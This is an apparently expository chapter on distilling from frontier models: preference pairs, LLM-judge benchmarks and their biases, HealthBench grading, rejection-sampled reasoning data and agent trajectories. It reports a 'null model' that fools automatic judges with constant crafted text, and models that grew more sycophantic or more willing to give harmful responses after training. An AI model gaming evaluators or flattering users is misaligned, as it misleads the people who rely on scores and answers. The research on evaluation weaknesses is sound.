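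A difference between the preferred and rejected responses doesn't always help. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model with those from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, the student got worse, and the probabilities it assigned to both the preferred and rejected responses fell during training. They suspect the student was learning to avoid good responses, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

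### What Olmo 3 and later models adopted

Ettinger and colleagues adopted delta learning for Olmo 3 but kept a frontier judge for part of the data. For the reasoning version, they found that more SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, but that pairing such traces with ones from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B gave a useful signal. They made 200,000 pairs this way without a judge, partly because few models with visible reasoning were available for a pool like UltraFeedback's.

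For the version that answers without a long reasoning trace, they first tried to update the older method by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using stronger models to write the responses. This brought no improvement. They suspected that the responses were now all too good to differ much in quality, so they always included weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one.

| Preference data | Average over 9 benchmarks |
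|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Olmo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, stronger models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and GPT-4.1's verdicts | 60.4 |

The final mixture combined 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 GPT-judged pairs and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. GPT-4.1's verdicts added 2.8 points to delta learning, which is the strongest evidence here for paying for a frontier model's verdicts. Nearly 70 per cent of that gain came from one benchmark, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

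Later work has found problems with the delta pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Sycophantic agreement means going along with the user when the model should not. The rate was lower after training on only the GPT-judged pairs than on only the delta pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines the risk that, if every pair comes from the same two models, the student will learn to recognize superficial habits that distinguish them. Using a wider set of models makes this harder.

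Developers still use the data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's reasoning pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. DPO at first lowered the model's accuracy, but the developers fixed this by switching off the mechanisms that spread work among those parts.

### The leverage of a verdict

Verdicts are short but not always cheap. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 read about 1,400 tokens of prompt and responses to score each set of four responses. GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about 3.7 cents per prompt, more than three times what Taori and colleagues paid for each complete example in Alpaca, although prices and text lengths had changed in between.

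A verdict also carries very little information. If each of Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts yields one label marking the better of two responses, the labels fit into about 34 kilobytes, compared with 21.7 megabytes for Alpaca's file of written examples. Training on these labels can make a model use a method more often, but a label can't describe a method that appears in neither response.

Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter version without reasoning traces improved from 6.7 to 23.5 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition after DPO. DPO probably led the model to write out more of the steps it had learned earlier, since it had started from a version already trained on long reasoning traces. The preferred responses also tended to be longer, and Ettinger and colleagues note that longer responses help on mathematics.

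Training on GPT-4o's labels and the responses they ranked improved Tülu 3 by 5.8 points over no preference training. Compared with pairs from two small models, the frontier judge's advantage disappears for Tülu 3 and was 2.8 points for Olmo 3. Blocking a follower from using a frontier judge to make preference pairs would therefore lower its scores on these benchmarks fairly little. Olmo 3 could still have scored 57.6 without any verdicts from GPT-4.1, slightly more than it scored with those verdicts alone.

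## AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and reliance on proprietary judges

Developers also use a frontier model's judgments to choose between versions of their own model. Having people compare the versions' answers is slow, so from 2023 many developers turned to benchmarks in which a proprietary model, usually one of OpenAI's, picks the better of two answers.

### From prompts to a win rate

Such a benchmark needs a set of prompts, a baseline model's answers to them, and a judge prompt, the standard text that tells the judge how to compare two answers. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. In the version that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also acts as the judge. It sees the two answers in random order and returns the probability that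 the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is

win rate(m, b) = 100 × the average of f(z_m, z_b, x) over all instructions

where x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the baseline b, and f is the judge's probability. If the judge returned 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 on three instructions, the win rate would be 50, the same as for a model identical to the baseline.

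Arena-Hard has harder prompts, which a frontier model helped to choose. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific or needing expert knowledge. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and drew 500 prompts from 250 topics. The checking cost about $500. Using Llama 3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, would have cost about $45 and improved on random prompts by a similar amount.

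Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares the tested model's answer with one from an older GPT-4 and gives a rating on a five-point scale, so a heavy loss counts more than a narrow one. It rates each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. A statistical model turns the 1,000 ratings into a win rate with a confidence interval. In 2024, judging one model cost about $20.

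### How often GPT-4 and people agree

The case for using GPT-4 as a judge rests largely on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and compared GPT-4's verdicts on six models' answers with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. When GPT-4 and a person both picked a winner, they agreed 85 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for two people. The 85 per cent figure is the better known, but it leaves out more than a third of the votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 per cent of the time and people agreed with each other 63 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

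Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the models, rising from about 70 per cent when they were similar to nearly 100 per cent when one was much better. Two versions of the same model are usually close, so a developer choosing between them is using the judge where it is least reliable. GPT-4 was also weak at judging mathematics, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials that contained one. This fell to three when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had it solve the problem separately and then showed it that solution while it judged.

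### Choosing among ten versions

Suppose a follower mixes its training data in ten different ways, trains a version of its model on each mixture, and wants to keep the best. Each version answers Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. The judge compares every answer with the baseline's in both orders, so the follower needs

10 versions × 500 prompts × 2 orders = 10,000 judge calls

or about $200 at the 2024 price. It keeps the winner, makes ten variations on it and starts again. Five rounds of this would take 50,000 calls and cost about $1,000, not counting the training, which would probably cost far more.

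Hill-climbing needs only the judge's ratings, so no frontier text enters the training data, although a follower could save the solution and explanation the judge writes each time and train on them. Each round passes on one choice out of ten, or about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10). A provider looking for its own phrases in the finished model would therefore find little evidence of this use. The provider might recognize the published judge prompt in the requests, but a follower can reword it.

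The judge can only pick from versions the follower has already made, so the gain depends on how much the ten versions differ. Some of the apparent gain is luck. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists a 95 per cent interval of about two points either way for a leading model on Arena-Hard, which implies a standard error of about one point. If ten versions were equally good and their errors independent, the highest scorer would still be about 1.5 points above the average. Judging the winner again on fresh prompts would expose most of this false gain.

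### Long answers and a constant answer

Fresh prompts do not correct a judge's bias, because the bias applies to them too. The best-documented bias is a preference for long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its AlpacaEval win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50 to 22.9 per cent, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3 per cent. A developer who kept the highest-scoring version in every round could end up with a long-winded model and mistake it for a better one.

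Their correction estimates how much of each verdict comes from length and removes that part. They fit the judge's verdicts with the formula

P(m wins) = logistic(quality + φ × tanh(d / s) + difficulty)

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability, d is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect for that model. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The difficulty term allows the gap between the models to vary from one instruction to another. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero. For example, take two models of equal quality, with φ = 0.8 and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The formula gives a win probability of about 65 per cent, and 50 per cent once the length term is gone.

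After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent, and the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, which could happen without any intent to cheat.

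Li, Chiang and colleagues extended the correction to headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the correction, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with it.

Such a correction covers only the features its designers thought of. Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that returned the same irrelevant text for every prompt. They crafted the text to confuse the judge, and it worked on prompts they had not used in making it. The null model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 86.5 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best verified real model. Its uncorrected win rate was 76.9 per cent, and the length correction raised it because the text was short. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Constant texts that merely praised themselves won less than 1 per cent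 of the time.

This matters most for public leaderboards, where a high rank brings publicity and nobody may read the answers. A team choosing among its own models would immediately notice one that always gives the same reply, but it could more easily miss the subtler tricks that Zheng, Pang and colleagues think someone determined to cheat could devise.

### Judges that favour their own students

A judge may also rate its own writing too highly. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's win rate was about 10 per cent higher when it judged itself than when people judged it, and an early Claude model's was about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues thought their data too limited to settle the question. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its judgments with those of Google's Gemini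 1.5 Pro reduced the bias.

The more relevant problem for a follower is that a judge may favour models trained on the judge's own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned copies against one another.

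The leakage score measures the bias between two teachers. It compares the win rate that each teacher gave its own student with the average of the win rates that both teachers gave that student. If GPT-4o gave its student 60 per cent and Gemini gave the same student 40, the average would be 50, and GPT-4o's figure would be 20 per cent higher than that average. The score is the mean of this excess for the two teachers.

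| Teachers and judges | Leakage, Mistral 7B (%) | Leakage, Qwen 2.5 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Li, Sun and colleagues call the leakage pervasive, but every large score in their main experiment involves Gemini, so the effect may depend on how much two judges' preferences differ. Style seems to account for much of it. The judges could not reliably recognize their own student models' answers, yet a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

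Leakage grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no safe threshold. This can mislead a follower that uses GPT-4o to choose among ten data mixtures, since GPT-4o may pick the mixture with the most GPT-4o answers for that reason alone. Switching to a different judge from the same company helps only partly. Leakage was still 8.9 per cent when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

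The bias was much smaller, at 5.2 per cent, when the teachers supplied preference labels for DPO instead of answers to imitate. That is somewhat reassuring about results such as Zephyr's, where GPT-4 both labelled the data and graded the tests.

### HealthBench and its GPT-4.1 grader

More specific instructions reduce the influence of a judge model's own preferences. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models' responses in conversations about health. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, describes HealthBench's 5,000 conversations as mostly synthetic, meaning generated by a language model. A group of 262 physicians in 60 countries wrote the 48,562 grading criteria. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each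 criterion, and that the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For a patient with chest pain, the criteria might give ten points for advising emergency care, five for asking when the pain began and three for avoiding jargon. A response that met the first and last would score 13 out of 18, or 72 per cent.

The expertise in HealthBench is therefore mostly human, and the frontier model applies it repeatedly. If the grader takes one criterion per request, a full test of one model needs at least 48,562 requests, almost fifty times as many as Arena-Hard. Comparing ten versions needs nearly half a million, although a developer could use the 1,000 conversations in the HealthBench Hard subset for most comparisons.

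OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also graded its own responses. The Decoder reported that it was among the models whose responses surpassed those of doctors on the benchmark. Written criteria should limit self-preference because the judge checks for specific content, such as a mention of emergency care, rather than rating the response overall, but many criteria still call for judgement.

A HealthBench score also depends on which model did the grading. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a version of the test for the Inspect evaluation software, uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default. Differences between models can be small compared with the effect of the grader. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, gives that model 65.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its high setting 63.3, a 1.8-point lead that means little unless the same grader scored both.

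### What happens when the judge changes

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, show how far scores can move with the grader. They scored three commercial research agents on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 weighted criteria, using two different graders. The benchmark's creators had earlier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores are the share of the available points that each agent earned:

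| Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.703 | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.441 | 0.579 | 0.618 |

OpenAI's agent ranked first under the old grader and second under both new ones. Its lead over Grok fell from 0.262 to 0.041 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the older Claude. The grading procedure may also have changed, so the new grader may not account for the whole change. But the two newer graders used the same procedure, and their scores for OpenAI's agent still differed by 0.151. They agreed on 78.5 per cent of individual criteria.

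A provider can force such a change on everyone by retiring a model. Gemini 1.5 became unavailable during Li, Sun and colleagues' study, before they tested the effect of style, so they used Gemini 2.0 as the judge and reported a new baseline, the 17.5 per cent given above. The earlier baselines were 23.6 per cent for GPT and 27.9 per cent for Gemini. Comparing the style results with those figures would have overstated the effect of the rewriting.

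The same can happen to a whole leaderboard. The baseline's answers are still on file, but without the old judge nobody can add a new model on equal terms. The usual fix is to rescore every model with a new judge. For 20 models on Arena-Hard, this takes 20,000 calls, or about $400 at the 2024 price, if someone has kept all their answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues expected a new judge to shift absolute scores, such as MT-Bench's, more than pairwise verdicts.

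Losing a judge harms a follower's model much less than losing a grader during reinforcement learning, because the model the follower has already chosen is unaffected. The follower can no longer compare its next version with its old results, but if it has kept its earlier models, it can compare them all again with another judge in a day or so.

### Open-weight judges as substitutes

A developer can avoid the problem by using a judge whose weights it can download and keep, but in 2024 this meant accepting a worse judge. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 70B scored 65.6 per cent on a measure of agreement with Chatbot Arena's human rankings, compared with 90.9 for GPT-4 Turbo. Not all proprietary judges did well, however, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 66.7.

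More recent evidence comes from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a study from Meta. They compared Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4o on two sets of answer pairs. JudgeBench contains difficult questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and PPE contains human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the better answer, where guessing would give 50:

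| Judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o with refined rubrics | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with refined rubrics | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Without rubrics, Llama and GPT-4o performed about equally. Llama's lead on JudgeBench was about six pairs out of 350, and neither model did much better than guessing there. *JudgeBench* (2024) had already reported 56.6 per cent for GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judge prompt. The refined rubrics came from a procedure in which the judge model writes criteria and keeps splitting any that too many answers satisfy. They helped GPT-4o considerably more than Llama, perhaps because each model wrote its own rubrics and GPT-4o wrote better ones. Llama's rubrics also drew on sample answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its improvement depended partly on frontier outputs.

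The judge's size also matters. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, the small Llama 3.1 8B matched the reference labels much less often than Gemini 3 Flash. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several models trained specifically to judge, including Prometheus and JudgeLM. Meta's comparison probably understates what an open-weight judge can do today, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024 and developers can now download stronger models.

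Habits have changed more slowly, and the developers of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both chose OpenAI's models as judges. They may have done so partly for convenience and partly so that others could compare scores with theirs. If a provider cut them off, they would lose that comparability, but they could still use a large open-weight judge to find out which of two versions was clearly better.

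## OpenThoughts and solutions filtered by automatic checking

GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics, but a program called a verifier can often check whether an answer is right or a piece of code works. A follower can therefore ask a stronger model for several solutions to each problem, run a verifier on them, and fine-tune its own model on the ones that pass. Developers call this rejection sampling.

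### Buying eight solutions to each problem

The training is usually ordinary SFT. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes methods for distilling reasoning as differing mainly in how they select or process the teacher's solutions. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) required mathematical answers to match the known answer exactly, and ran the code for programming problems. Neither check covers the intermediate steps, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass.

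Suppose that the teacher solves each problem 20 per cent of the time and the follower buys eight solutions per problem. The share of problems with at least one correct solution is

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

or 83 per cent. One sample per problem would have given 20 per cent, four 59 and sixteen 97. On average 1.6 of the eight solutions pass, so the follower pays for five solutions for every one it keeps.

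In tokens the ratio is worse, because failed attempts tend to be longer. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, measured a small reasoning model on the 2024 AIME and found that it used about 8,000 tokens when it was right and 18,000 when it was wrong. With those lengths, each kept solution costs

8,000 + 4 × 18,000 = 80,000 tokens

and 90 per cent of what the follower buys goes to waste. A follower that wants only one solution per problem should stop at the first that passes. If it bought all eight and kept one, it would pay for about 154,000 tokens per solved problem.

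Real problems vary in difficulty, which lowers the share solved. If the teacher solves half the problems 40 per cent of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 20 per cent, but with eight samples per problem it solves only 49 per cent of all the problems. The kept solutions also come disproportionately from the easier problems.

### What the OpenThoughts project tested

Guha and colleagues, from Stanford, the University of Washington, the company Bespoke Labs and many other institutions, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which steps in such a pipeline matter. In most of them, they built a set of 31,600 solutions, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, code and science. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions except in experiments that tested the choice of teacher. Each set cost roughly $300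 through DeepSeek's API, or about a cent per solution. Taori and colleagues had paid the same per example for Alpaca, whose examples were much shorter. Guha and colleagues also searched a large web crawl for ready-made reasoning traces and found few that resembled R1's.

The choice of questions made a large difference. Among 27 sources of coding questions, all answered by R1, the average score ranged from 21.6 to 38.8. It did not seem to matter whether people or models wrote the questions. On the mathematics benchmarks, the best model-written set scored 58.8 and the best human-written set 58.5. Mixing in more sources lowered the scores. For code, the best two sources together averaged 41.3, and the best sixteen averaged 36.4.

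Using OpenAI's models to choose the harder questions within a source also helped. For code, GPT-4o-mini rated each question's difficulty and the researchers kept the most difficult, which raised the average from 39.7 for a random selection to 43.0. For mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini answered each question and they kept the questions with the longest answers, which raised the average from 35.2 to 41.9. They then discarded the answers, so a closed model added almost seven points without supplying any of the text in the solutions. The method is sensitive to the choice of model, and the average for mathematics fell to 6.8 when they used the lengths of GPT-4o-mini's answers instead.

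They also varied the number of solutions per question while keeping the total fixed. With duplicate questions removed, sixteen solutions to each of about 2,000 science questions gave a score of 36.2, and one solution to each of 31,600 gave 35.0. For mathematics, one solution per question did slightly better, with 41.7 compared with 40.1. A follower with few good questions can therefore get more out of them by asking each one repeatedly. A provider might notice the repetition, although people who test models also ask the same question many times.

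The final dataset, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, has 850,000 solutions in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science, with sixteen samples per question. The model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53 per cent on the 2025 AIME, 52 per cent on recent problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, and 54 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It averaged 55.3 over twelve benchmarks, up from 24.0 before training. The teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, averaged 64.2, so training closed more than three quarters of the gap between the two models.

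The model also became less safe. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the share of fully harmful responses rose from 14.5 to 55.5 per cent. The reasoning also did not always carry over to small variations of a problem. OpenThinker-32B, a larger model from an earlier release, was nearly always right on some versions of a simple word problem and nearly always wrong on another that needed the same method. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent.

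### Why filtering the answers added little

To test answer filters, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 solutions and had each filter choose 31,600. The table gives the average over the eight benchmarks for each kind of training data:

| Filter | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200) | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Answer agrees with the majority of samples | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
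| A GPT model judges the answer correct | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

The random half is the fair comparison because it has the same number of solutions. Filtering with a GPT model did worse than the random half in mathematics and science, and about a point better in code. No filter clearly beat training on everything, so OpenThoughts, the project that did the most to test rejection sampling, used no answer filter in its final dataset.

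These filters had no reference answers, so they may have discarded good solutions. The project's first large dataset, OpenThoughts-114K, used answer matching and unit tests to verify solutions. This verification raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1 to 64.5 but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter student from 45.0 to 41.9.

Verification may do harm by removing useful material along with the errors. Proofs, for example, are hard for a program to check, but when Guha and colleagues removed the proof questions from OpenThoughts-114K, the smaller model's average fell from 41.9 to 39.4. Unreliable verifiers make this worse. In another experiment, a student trained on solutions that passed unit tests written by GPT-4o-mini scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, while one trained on a random selection scored 38.5.

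Filtering solutions by the student model's own probabilities has shown more promise. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) describes taking several R1 solutions to a problem and keeping the one that the student already gives the highest probability per token. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score by about four points over ordinary distillation. The method needs no verifier, and it works with a closed API because the follower selects the solutions afterwards on its own machines.

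A student model trained on filtered solutions can outperform its teacher on a narrow task. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify 2,000 US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each, and kept the answers that agreed with the majority. R1 was right 73.9 per cent of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter student was right 81.9 per cent of the time. Filtering by experts' labels instead gave 82.8 per cent, so majority voting worked nearly as well. The published results include no unfiltered run, so they don't show how much either filter contributed.

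### Wrong answers and shuffled steps

If wrong answers do so little damage, the student must be learning something other than the answers. Li, Cao and colleagues, at Berkeley and the company Anyscale, tested this by corrupting the training data in controlled ways. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, generated by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of Alibaba's reasoning model. For comparison, they trained on the same number of solutions with wrong answers. They also altered the correct solutions, for example by replacing digits at random or reordering the reasoning steps, which a Llama model had separated.

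| Training data | Average over 4 mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half the digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All the digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All the steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All the steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5 |

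Li, Cao and colleagues stress that a model trained on wrong solutions scored only 3.2 points lower than one trained on correct solutions. But correct solutions raised the starting model's score by 9.6 points and wrong ones by 6.4, so a third of the benefit was lost. Shuffling all the steps removed the whole benefit. More than 92 per cent of the responses from a model trained on shuffled steps began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider.

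The student seems to have learned to try an approach, check it and go back when it fails. It probably had most of the mathematical knowledge already. Other results fit this reading. Fine-tuning less than 5 per cent of the parameters worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them. The fine-tuned models also did about as well in one attempt at each problem as the original models did in the best of 2 to 16. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved fewer than 10 per cent of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, gained little from fine-tuning.

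The claim in the paper's subtitle that structure, "not content", is what matters is too strong. When every digit in the training solutions was random, the model could barely solve anything. Training on solutions with wrong answers is also a milder test than it sounds, because such a solution may contain mostly correct steps and a single slip near the end.

The length of the traces also matters. When Guha and colleagues removed traces longer than 2,048 tokens from a set of 12,000, the student's average score on four benchmarks fell from 51.4 to 34.2, though part of that fall must come from having fewer examples. Li, Cao and colleagues found that training on conventional short solutions lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 84.8 to 70.4. Training on long traces instead raised it from 84.8 to 89.2.

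Occasional errors in a provider's model output would therefore do little to stop a rival from learning from that output. Withholding the reasoning should do more, since a student model learns much less from a finished solution alone.

### How open-weight teachers took over

Guha and colleagues trace the spread of this kind of distillation to models such as Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which let users see long reasoning traces. R1 and QwQ also had downloadable weights, and public projects soon switched to them. The Berkeley group used QwQ's preview version to make a dataset called Sky-T1, which Bespoke Labs then rebuilt with R1 as the teacher. The s1 dataset, which has only 1,000 questions, first used Gemini's traces, and its makers later released a version with R1's.

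An open-weight teacher such as QwQ-32B has practical advantages, because its Apache 2.0 licence is permissive and Guha and colleagues could run it on their own machines. Generating the final dataset there took 22,000 H100 GPU hours.

They found no loss of quality from using R1 as the teacher either. When R1, Gemini and Claude 3.7 answered the s1 questions, the model trained on R1's answers scored 95.4 on MATH-500, compared with 93.0 for Gemini's and 87.0 for Claude's. Claude was also a slightly worse teacher than R1 in two further experiments. In one, it wrote solutions to 10,000 coding problems, and 5,800 passed verification. A model trained on these scored 32.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.1 for one trained on R1's solutions.

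A teacher's own scores turned out to be a poor guide. QwQ-32B is much smaller than R1 and scored slightly lower on average, but its students did better:

| Teacher | Its own average (12 benchmarks) | Student trained on code | Student trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 64.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.3 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45.2 | 29.0 | 30.6 |

Microsoft's Phi-4 did badly partly because it left out the tags that the evaluation software uses to find code. QwQ's advantage over R1 may come from its similarity to the student, since both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and probably write in similar ways.

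*TraceForge* (2026) offers some support for that explanation. Its developers trained a generator to write reasoning in the style of the student's own model family, using only examples from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms allow this. With the same questions and answers, students trained on these traces beat students trained on the teacher's own traces by 3.7 and 7.1 points in two comparisons. The developers also describe a variant in which Qwen3.8-Max writes the answers, for teams wary of training on answers from Claude or OpenAI's models. They report essentially the same performance, so the closed models' answers seem to have been replaceable in this case.

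Some researchers still use closed models as teachers. For *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 2,674 questions with their answers and had it summarize the reasoning that connects them. This worked for 90 per cent of the questions, though many models could do such a narrow job. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses a stronger closed model, GPT-5.6-Luna, whose users see its answers but not its reasoning. A separate model reconstructed a plausible trace from each question and answer. Students trained on both the reconstructed traces and Luna's answers scored 6.4 points higher on MATH-500 and 8.9 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than students trained on the answers alone.

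That result suggests a follower can recover part of what a provider hides. We can't infer from it whether Luna is a better teacher than an open-weight model, because both training sets contained Luna's answers. The comparison between Claude 3.7 and R1 is more direct, but both models date from early 2025, and closed models have improved a great deal since. Closed models could still help on problems that no open-weight model can solve, where rejection sampling from an open teacher would yield no correct solutions.

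### Reinforcement learning on the same problems

A developer with a set of problems and a verifier can also train its model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. Reinforcement learning can use the failed attempts that rejection sampling discards.

Guha and colleagues compared their model with others of seven or eight billion parameters:

| Model | Training data and method | Average over 12 benchmarks |
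|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 800,000 examples, SFT | 42.9 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 119,000 problems, RL | 51.6 |
| AceReason | 57,000 problems, RL | 52.9 |
| Nemotron Nano | 3.9 million examples, SFT and RL | 53.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million examples, SFT | 55.3 |

SFT came out ahead, but the reinforcement learning models had also learned from R1, because Skywork-OR1 and AceReason both started from DeepSeek's distilled model. Reinforcement learning then added about nine and ten points, respectively, without further teacher output. AceReason also beat OpenThinker3 on the 2024 AIME, 71 to 69.

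A large model can learn without any worked examples, as R1-Zero did, but a small one may fail too often to learn this way. If a student solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, 17 per cent of its groups of eight attempts contain no success, and it learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 1 per cent, that share is 92 per cent. Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions first can raise the student's success rate enough to avoid this problem. Because R1 and QwQ are free to download, a provider could not prevent this by refusing to supply solutions.

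## SWE-Gym and demonstrations collected from frontier agents

Each solution in OpenThoughts is a single piece of text, but repairing a large codebase takes many steps, most of which depend on the results of earlier ones. This is work for an agent, a language model connected to tools such as a command line and a file editor. A rival developer can have a frontier model do this work, save each run's trajectory, and fine-tune its own model on the runs that succeed.

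### A short bug-fixing run

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program fails to merge overlapping bookings when they arrive out of order. A frontier model might fix the fault like this:

| Part of the run | Contents | Written by | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | The user's report | User | No |
| Search | A guess that the fault is in the merging code, and a command to find it | Model | Yes |
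| Output | The name of one file | Computer | No |
| File read | A command to print the file | Model | Yes |
| Output | The file's 60 lines | Computer | No |
| Edit | The reasoning that the function never sorts its list, a line that sorts it, and a command to run the tests | Model | Yes |
| Output | Eleven tests pass, and one fails because the function now reorders the caller's own list | Computer | No |
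| Second edit | A change that sorts a copy instead, and a command to run the tests again | Model | Yes |
| Output | All twelve tests pass | Computer | No |
| Finish | A message that ends the run | Model | Yes |

The final patch is the difference between the code before and after the run, which here is one new line. The follower applies the patch to a clean copy of the code and runs the tests to decide whether to keep the run.

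*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) writes such a run as

τ = (d, y₁, o₁, …, y_T, o_T)

where d is the issue, y_t is what the model writes at step t (its reasoning and an action), and o_t is the computer's output. Fine-tuning minimizes

L = −average of log π(y_t | h_t)

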